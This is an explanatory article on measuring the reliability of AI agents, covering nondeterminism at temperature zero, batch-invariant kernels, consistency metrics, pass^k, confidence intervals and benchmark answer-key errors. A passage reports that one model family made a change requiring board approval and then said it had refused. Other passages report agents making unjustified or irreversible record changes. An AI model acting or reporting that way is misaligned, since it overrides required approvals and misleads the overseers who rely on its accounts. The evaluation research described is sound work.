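# Measuring the reliability of deployed AI systems: accuracy, output stability and internal monitoring

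## What reliability means for an AI system, and why its outputs vary

An AI system is reliable if the people who use it can count on it to do its job each time. Systems that run on language models often fall short because, unlike most software, they can give different answers to the same request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent, a language model with tools for acting on bookings. Over five runs, each a complete attempt at the same task, the agent approves a customer's refund request three times and denies it twice, even though the order and the refund policy are the same. Such an agent would treat customers in the same position differently, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

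### The engineering definition

Engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the probability of "performing as required" over a time interval, under given conditions. Those conditions include how people operate the item, how much stress it bears, its surroundings and its maintenance. If a type of pump has a reliability of 0.98 over 1,000 hours at a stated pressure, about 98 of every 100 such pumps should run for the full 1,000 hours without failing. According to a companion entry, the interval can also be measured in operating cycles or distance run, provided that the engineer states the unit.

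Every part of this definition is awkward to apply to a language model. Performing "as required" presupposes a written requirement. The refund agent has a policy to follow, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a summary of a contract is good enough. The interval also fits poorly, because a model's weights do not wear out and the natural unit is the run. If a system succeeds in 99% of runs and its failures are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The measure pass^k applies this idea to a single task, giving the probability that all k runs succeed. Engineers also usually assume that the item works at the start of the interval, whereas a model may fail a task on the first run and every run after it.

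The conditions are the hardest part. They include the wording of the request, the documents that come with it, and the model's tools and version. They also include how busy the server is, which the user cannot see but which matters because of how a model produces text.

### From hidden states to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a further network transforms the result. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process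 for the next. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) treats this process as a dynamical system in which the prompt is the starting point and a deterministic rule carries the hidden states from each step to the next.

The software normally picks each token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies the softmax. If there are two candidate tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

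### Why outputs vary even at temperature zero

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

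The variation in outputs begins with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two fours first, the total would be 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and found 102 different totals.

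Thinking Machines Lab found that the timing of the cores in a graphics processor (GPU) mostly does not explain why the order changes when the prompt is the same. Many people attribute the change to this timing because the cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. But the operations that a model normally uses to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first, so the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical results down to the last bit.

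To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide the work differently depending on how much there is. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. Some cores would sit idle if the kernel did this with a small batch, so it may split a long sum into pieces, send them to different cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the total. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but each user sends only one of those requests, and the rest depend on traffic.

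*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this account. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model across GPUs were fixed. Changing the number of other requests in the batch could alter a result, but changing their content never did. The exception was a kernel for compressed weights, which gave different probabilities on repeated runs even under fixed conditions. Splitting the model over a different number of GPUs can also change results, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* aims to remove.

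Most rounding differences are too small to affect the text. But when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The texts then diverge, because the model computes each later token from everything before it. The hidden states can also amplify small differences. Jaca and colleagues added small random changes to a prompt's numerical representation and found that nearby trajectories stayed close for a while and then diverged abruptly. In their analysis, attention and the feed-forward network enlarged such changes, while other components damped them.

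*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this variation affects correctness. It tested the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, at temperature zero. Load alone changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0% at the three levels. Some answers turned from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the average hid nearly all of the changes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the final answer changed on 16 problems. These are short problems with a single answer. An agent that takes dozens of steps has more points at which its output can vary, and one changed word in a command can change all the input it receives afterwards.

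### The remedy and its adoption

Thinking Machines Lab proposed to make the kernels batch-invariant, meaning that the order of additions for one request stays the same whatever else is in the batch. This required changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, the simplest fix is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size, which loses some speed. Attention is harder because a kernel often has to divide a long text among cores. The usual method might cut 1,000 stored entries into four pieces of 250, but the number of pieces varies with the load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of a piece instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232 every time. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with a better attention kernel.

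Developers of serving software adopted this quickly. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. Its main open-source rival, vLLM, followed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving and reports minimal overhead.

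In late 2026, operators still have to switch on deterministic inference. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists it as disabled by default. Speed is one likely reason. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, so the slowdown may be temporary.

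The existing deterministic modes are also incomplete. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if the same model, set-up, prompt and sampling state always produce logits that match bit for bit at every position, however the server schedules the work. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, every deterministic configuration of both programs failed some comparisons in every category. With one attention kernel, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched 193 of 296 pairs when only the batch changed, compared with 70 in its default mode. The test is demanding because logits can differ without changing the chosen word.

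Customers of commercial services have even less control, because they cannot choose the provider's kernels and some cannot set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature setting. Rabanser and colleagues met the same limit with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They set the temperature to zero where they could and otherwise kept the providers' defaults, so the variation they measured in reasoning models may come partly from ordinary sampling.

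Perfect determinism would not solve the larger problem of wrong outputs. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still produce them. The refund agent, for example, might deny a valid claim five times out of five.

### Five measures

Researchers therefore use several measures. The simplest is the success rate, the share of runs that end in a correct result. If the airline's policy allows the refund, the agent's success rate on that request is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Accuracy is the success rate averaged over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Five runs give only a rough estimate, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would still get three or fewer right out of five about 8% of the time.

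An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it runs the same input. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task, and average the scores over tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The refund request, with p = 0.6, scores 0.04. Two agents with 60% accuracy on the same ten tasks can differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in three out of five runs on every task, its consistency is 0.04. A company could avoid giving the first agent the four tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

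A model capable enough to be always right would also be always consistent, which would make this measure redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that agents remain far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

Robustness is the degree to which a system's results stay the same when something changes that should not matter, such as the phrasing of a request or the order of fields in a database. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind a perturbation. One measure of robustness is accuracy under perturbation divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks as first worded and 72 after rewording scores 0.9. The term "stability" covers both consistency and robustness.

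Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 15 percentage points and the second has none, so the weighted average is 9 points.

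AUROC measures how well a score separates errors from correct answers. It is the probability that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's own confidence can serve as the detector if lower confidence counts as a higher score. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two errors have 0.7 and 0.5. The error has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one error and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A well-calibrated model can still have a poor AUROC. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

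### What an evaluator can see

Access to the system determines which measures are practical. Anyone who can use a system can read its text, repeat a request, reword it, or ask the model how confident it is. Some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to its words. In the Feynman experiment, those probabilities could have shown in a single run that two continuations were almost equally likely, whereas someone with only the text would have needed many runs to find the rarer one. Anything computed from the prompt, the text or these probabilities is an output-side signal. Hidden states are usually available only to the developer or anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something such as an error from these states.

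There are three rival views of which evidence of reliability should count most. On the first, it is accuracy, because users need correct results. On the second, it is stability under repetition and perturbation, because an average can hide unpredictable behavior. On the third, it is the model's hidden states, monitored while it runs, because they may reveal errors that the text does not. The views differ on four questions. Does agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, show that this answer is correct? Do internal signals add anything to what the outputs already show? Can a score be a valid measure of stability? And do results obtained before release hold in use, when drift may change both the system and the requests it receives?

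## The case for accuracy: success rates on benchmarks

The simplest way to find out whether a system does its job is to give it tasks with known answers and count how many it gets right. People who put accuracy first argue that nothing can replace checking against known answers, because a system can be consistently wrong. An agent that denies every valid refund is consistent, and it may do so however customers word their requests. Only someone who knows that the policy allows these refunds can tell that the agent is failing.

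An agent's own account of its work can't replace the comparison either. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models as agents that could change the records of a simulated company. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. One family of models made the change anyway but said it had refused. Anyone grading those runs from the transcript would have counted them as safe refusals. Khurdi caught them by comparing the database before and after each run.

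Most other measures of reliability also require knowing the correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues use success rates to measure consistency, robustness and calibration, so an evaluator without an answer key could not compute them.

### The redundancy objection

A stronger version of the view is that separate measures of reliability are redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their own work. A model that is always right is consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. They compare this with fairness in machine learning, where a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more errors about one group of people than about another.

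Accuracy also limits inconsistency, even below 100%. If a system's accuracy is a, its consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task, is at least (2a − 1)². The score equals this minimum when p is the same for every task. At 60% accuracy the minimum is only 0.04, so accuracy barely constrains consistency, but the minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

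Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only at perfect accuracy and is "practically vacuous" for current models. They expect models to stay short of perfection because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, the score alone does not show whether an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks that its developers could debug. An agent may also score well on a benchmark but much worse after minor changes to the input.

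The appeal to harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply. An airline that wants an agent to handle refunds does not need it to solve the hardest tasks researchers can devise, and a model may master refunds long before it can solve those tasks.

A better reason is that people use these systems many times, which magnifies small differences. Suppose an agent has 99% accuracy, and its owner wants to know on what share of tasks it would succeed 100 times in a row. The share is 99% if the agent always fails on 1% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, but about 37% if it has a 1% chance of failing on every run of every task. The owner can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of agent they have.

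### The precision of a success rate

A success rate on a benchmark is an estimate of the true rate, meaning the rate on all tasks of that kind. If an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, its true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. The textbook formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. In this example, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 84.1% to 95.9%. If many evaluators repeated the experiment with fresh tasks, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

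In practice, textbook 95% confidence intervals contain the true success rate less than 95% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known success rates and found that, with 100 tasks, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method breaks down completely at a perfect score, where the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which would imply that a system with 100 successes can never fail.

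Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. *CogniLoad* (2025), which introduces a reasoning benchmark, gives the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 90 successes in 100 tasks, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. With 100 successes it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

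Running each task several times narrows the confidence interval, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, attributes the uncertainty to both the choice of tasks and the randomness of the model's answers. Repetition reduces only the second. In an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the estimate by a third, and running it six times reduces it by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many runs are added, so an evaluator who wants greater precision eventually needs more tasks.

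Miller also warns against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time could then get it right every time.

Miller recommends comparing two models by giving them the same tasks and averaging the difference in their scores on each task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so the differences vary less than the scores do. This makes it easier to detect a real gap between the models.

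### Testing for rare failures

Many uses of AI require a success rate far above 90%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and fails once in 10,000 runs still fails about once a day. Testers can use the rule of three to show that failures are this rare. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from the probability of n successes in a row, which is (1 − f)ⁿ if the failure rate is f. The highest plausible failure rate is the one that would give such a record only a 5% chance, so the tester solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is approximately −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

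After 100 clean runs, the tester can therefore claim only a failure rate below 3%. To claim less than one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one of them fails. Published evaluations of agents are much smaller. The nine models in Khurdi's evaluation completed 2,128 runs in total. Even if these had all been clean, independent runs of a single agent, they would have supported only a claim of less than about one failure in 700.

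Engineers met this problem decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before it failed. Testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

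Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can assume independence, and testing for joint failures that rare would take as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

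Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing. For this observer, the chance that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing is only 50%. Confidence in a much longer period has to come from other evidence, such as the record of similar products, which they found was usually weak too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

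These results do not rule out more modest claims. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied setting one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. At 50 cents a run, for example, 30,000 runs of an AI agent would cost $15,000, which many companies could pay. Littlewood and Strigini added that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so other doubts now mattered more, including whether testers could trust the procedure for judging which outputs are correct.

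### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The rule of three applies only to independent runs. Suppose a tester runs each of 300 tasks 100 times and sees no failures. Those 30,000 clean runs do not justify a claim that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 requests. Some kinds of request may make the agent fail every time, and the tester has sampled only 300 requests. By the rule of three, such requests could still make up as much as 1% of the total. Khurdi gave every run a fresh copy of the database so that one run could not affect the next. This makes repeated runs of the same task independent, but it does not increase the number of tasks sampled.

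Different tasks can also be related. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The tasks must also be representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that testers had no way to carry a result over from one environment to another. The designers of an emergency shutdown system know what demands it will face. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI agents have no fixed set of demands, because they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that their designers did not anticipate. A clean record on a benchmark supports claims only about similar requests, and real work may differ.

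### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark's success rate is only as reliable as its answer key. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for agents, simulates customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can search and change a database of bookings or orders. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the state that the answer key specifies.

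*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Princeton University's page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the faults. The page for the corrected version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, adds that some tasks involved dates in the past, which made the customer's request impossible. An agent that completed all 26 sound tasks correctly could have scored as little as 52% on the full set.

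Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, accuracy was substantially higher for every agent. Predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows) also improved for almost all of them. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

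Rabanser and colleagues expected the gain in predictability, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. The formula for consistency may explain why that measure behaved differently. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks on every run with 100% confidence, but the key has the wrong answer for ten of them. The agent's measured accuracy will be 80%, and it will seem overconfident by 20 percentage points. But its consistency score will be a perfect 1, because the same ten tasks are marked wrong on every run. Correcting the key would raise its measured accuracy to 100% and remove the apparent overconfidence, while its consistency would stay at 1.

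Errors in the answer key are mainly a problem for the accuracy view. They also limit how rare a failure a test can detect. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect agent will seem to fail once in 1,000 tasks, and further testing will not show that it does better. Removing faulty tasks makes the benchmark smaller and its result less precise. For example, an agent that solves 20 of 26 tasks has a 95% Wilson interval from 58% to 89%.

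An agent can get credit for a lucky result even when the answer key is correct. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes tests on a later version of the airline tasks in which necessary lookups failed. Some agents still completed the task, but they changed records without the information needed to justify the change. For example, an agent might fail to retrieve a customer's ticket type and grant a refund anyway. If the ticket happened to be refundable, the final database would match the key, but the airline would lose money if the agent did the same for a customer with a non-refundable ticket.

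### What an average hides

Even if the answer key is correct and the sample is large, a single success rate does not show which tasks the agent fails, whether it fails the same ones each time, or how serious the failures are.

Reporting results for each task lets an evaluator see which tasks fail, but one run per task may miss some failures. Khurdi studied this for damaging failures, defined as irreversible changes to records outside the task's scope. Each model attempted 20 tasks, with 8 to 32 runs per task. No model caused damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development of the test, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. In a separate group of models that Khurdi reserved for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, based on only five combinations.

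More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, from 7 of 20 for a small model down to 1 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study. This supports the idea that capability improves reliability, although the models also differed in other ways, such as training. The remaining damage was no easier to find. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of its one damaging task, the change that needed a board's approval. A tester would need 18 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

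Khurdi used a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling probably explains much of the variation. Companies often run agents with similar settings, which makes the result relevant to them. But the result covers only damage, and an agent that harms nothing may still fail a particular task every time.

Failures vary even more in severity than in frequency. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists failures by agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Each counts as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

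Serious failures may come from only a few of an agent's steps. Cuadron and colleagues separated steps that change records from steps that only read them, and looked for where failed runs departed from successful ones. On the airline tasks, each additional departure in a step that changed records reduced the odds of success by up to 92%. A reduction that large would lower a 90% chance of success to 42%.

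Someone who favours accuracy can answer much of this criticism while still comparing outputs with correct results. An evaluator could run each task many times, report each task's success rate separately, and weight each failure by the harm it causes. Khurdi's method already does part of this by assigning each damaging change a severity and, where the database contains prices, a dollar value.

Even when an average weights failures by their consequences, many harmless runs can offset a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement. Otherwise, an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused catastrophic harm the other 1% could still score highly.

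## The case for consistency: repeating the same task

People who put consistency first consider a user deciding whether to hand over a task. Seeing an agent succeed once helps the user decide only if the next run is likely to end the same way. If the user can't predict how the next run will end, someone has to check every result, however high the agent's average success rate is.

*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study of agents, compares an agent to a coworker. Someone who is "right today and wrong tomorrow" about the same thing is not a reliable colleague, even if they are usually right. The essay uses accuracy to mean how often a system fails and reliability to mean how it fails. It draws on fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor's protection system must respond in the same way every time conditions call for a shutdown.

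Consistency matters most when an AI agent acts without review, such as when it issues a refund. It matters less when a programmer reviews an assistant's suggestions and can discard the bad ones. In creative work, some variation is necessary, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless.

### From one success to repeated success

Researchers first used repeated runs to find out whether a system could succeed at least once. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated informal descriptions of programs into code. It could compile and test up to B candidate programs for each task, and the main measure, "success rate at B", was the share of tasks for which it found an acceptable program within that limit. The system's first candidate worked about a quarter of the time, but with 100 trials it solved 44.7% of the tasks.

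*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, a standard measure. In the paper's tests, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

This measure suits programming because automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing without tests, by taking the program the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. With 100 attempts per problem, a further-trained version of Codex solved 44.5% of the problems this way, compared with 77.5% using tests.

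An airline's refund agent cannot choose the best of several attempts, because a wrong refund has already gone out by the time anyone checks it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. They contrasted pass@k, which suits discovering solutions, with the repeated success that work such as customer service needs. Sierra, which developed τ-bench, presents this emphasis on repeated success as the benchmark's main difference from traditional ones.

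A change that improves one of the two measures can worsen the other. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps when one success is enough, but it could also make an agent less dependable on any single run.

### Estimating the two measures

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the n runs. Of these choices, C(c,k) contain only successes, which gives the estimate

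pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Similarly, C(n−c,k) of the choices contain only failures. All the others contain at least one success, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The evaluator calculates pass^k and pass@k for each task and averages each metric over the benchmark. The refund agent succeeded in three of its five runs, and five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 0.3. Both failed in only one pair, so at least one run succeeded in the other nine, and pass@2 is 0.9.

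Putting the observed success rate straight into the probability formulas makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low on average. Here it would give 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2. Chen and colleagues show this bias for pass@k, and the same problem affects pass^k. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 50% that runs a task twice has a 25% chance of two successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of none. The squares of the observed rates average 0.375, but the true pass^2 is 0.25. The counting formula gives 1 after two successes and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

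The counting method requires at least k runs of each task. With exactly k runs, a task scores 1 for pass^k if every run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues ran each problem 200 times to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Yao and colleagues applied pass^k to the 115 tasks in the retail part of τ-bench. The best agent used GPT-4o, then a leading model, and had a success rate of 61%, but its pass^8 was below 25%. With the same success rate, an agent that always got the same result on a given task would have had a pass^8 of 61%, while one with a 61% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of 2%. The GPT-4o agent's score was between these two, so it could repeat some tasks dependably but not others.

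This result reflects both consistency and robustness. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the agent and 1 for the simulated customer. The customer had the same instructions in every run but could word the request differently, so the agent's input varied. This is realistic, because real customers vary their wording too, but the test can't show how much the agent's behavior would vary if the input stayed the same.

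### Two agents with the same average

The earlier comparison of two agents with 60% accuracy shows how far these measures can diverge as the number of runs grows. Agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any given run.

| Runs (k) | A: pass^k | A: pass@k | B: pass^k | B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
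| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.9999 |

With five attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, B would solve nearly every task, while A would still fail four. If nobody can check the answers, A is the better choice, because its owner can assign staff to the four tasks it fails.

A's advantage depends on tasks recurring. Someone who brings a single random task has a 60% chance of success with either agent. The advantage also depends on A's owner finding out which tasks it fails. Consistency makes this easier, because one run of each task is enough to identify A's failures and a developer can reproduce them at will.

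The gap between pass@k and pass^k measures inconsistency. If p is the success rate on a task, the gap at k = 2 is 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two runs end differently. The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2p − 1)², equals 1 minus twice this probability. B's score of 0.04 therefore means two of its runs end differently 48% of the time.

Unlike pass^k, this score does not increase with success, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A buyer therefore needs both the consistency score and the accuracy figure.

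### Consistency of actions and costs

Rabanser and colleagues call the score for results "outcome consistency". They also measure whether an agent works the same way each time, because a company that has to audit an agent's decisions may care about the steps as well as the result.

One measure compares how often the agent uses each type of action. For each run, the evaluator calculates the share of steps that went to each type, such as searching or editing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures the difference between two runs. If P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average, the divergence is

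½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the types of action. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no actions in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs.

Another measure compares the order of the actions using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. The evaluator divides this number by the length of the longer sequence, averages over pairs and subtracts the result from 1.

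Suppose the refund agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and pays the refund. In a second run, it checks the policy before looking up the booking. Both runs use each action once, so they score 1 for frequency, but turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so they score 0.33 for order. In a third run, the agent skips the policy check, which scores 0.81 for frequency and 0.67 for order when compared with the first run. The harmless swap therefore gets a lower score for order than the missing check, which could cost the airline money.

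*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of edit distance that gives more weight to differences near the end of a run. Its rationale is that an agent may need to explore at the start, while variation near the end suggests it is still uncertain. This weighting reduces the penalty for some harmless differences, but a difference's position is only a rough guide to its importance.

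The last measure covers resources such as money, time and calls to outside services. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation over runs by the mean to get the coefficient of variation. They average these coefficients, and the score is e to the power of minus that average. If an agent's runs cost $1 on average with a standard deviation of 25 cents, its score on cost alone is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. They use only successful runs so that failures do not distort the comparison.

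The overall consistency score averages the two measures of actions, then gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Only a third of the score therefore depends on whether the agent gets the same result. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied actions can be useful, for example when an agent meets an unexpected obstacle, and suggest that users leave out measures that do not suit their purpose.

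### The design of the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline portion of τ-bench. GAIA's questions require several steps of research, often with web browsing, files or code, and each has one short correct answer. The study used 165 of these questions, at three levels of difficulty. It also used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no errors.

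The models date from March 2024 to May 2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5.
- Google: the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, and the smaller Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3.5.
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4, and two small models, Claude 3 Haiku and its successor, 3.5 Haiku.

The study's online dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covered the same 15 models in late November 2026. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash was newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to the dashboard, the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, so the results cover no model released after May 2026.

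Each agent ran every task five times with the original instructions. To test robustness to wording, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Another test changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock.

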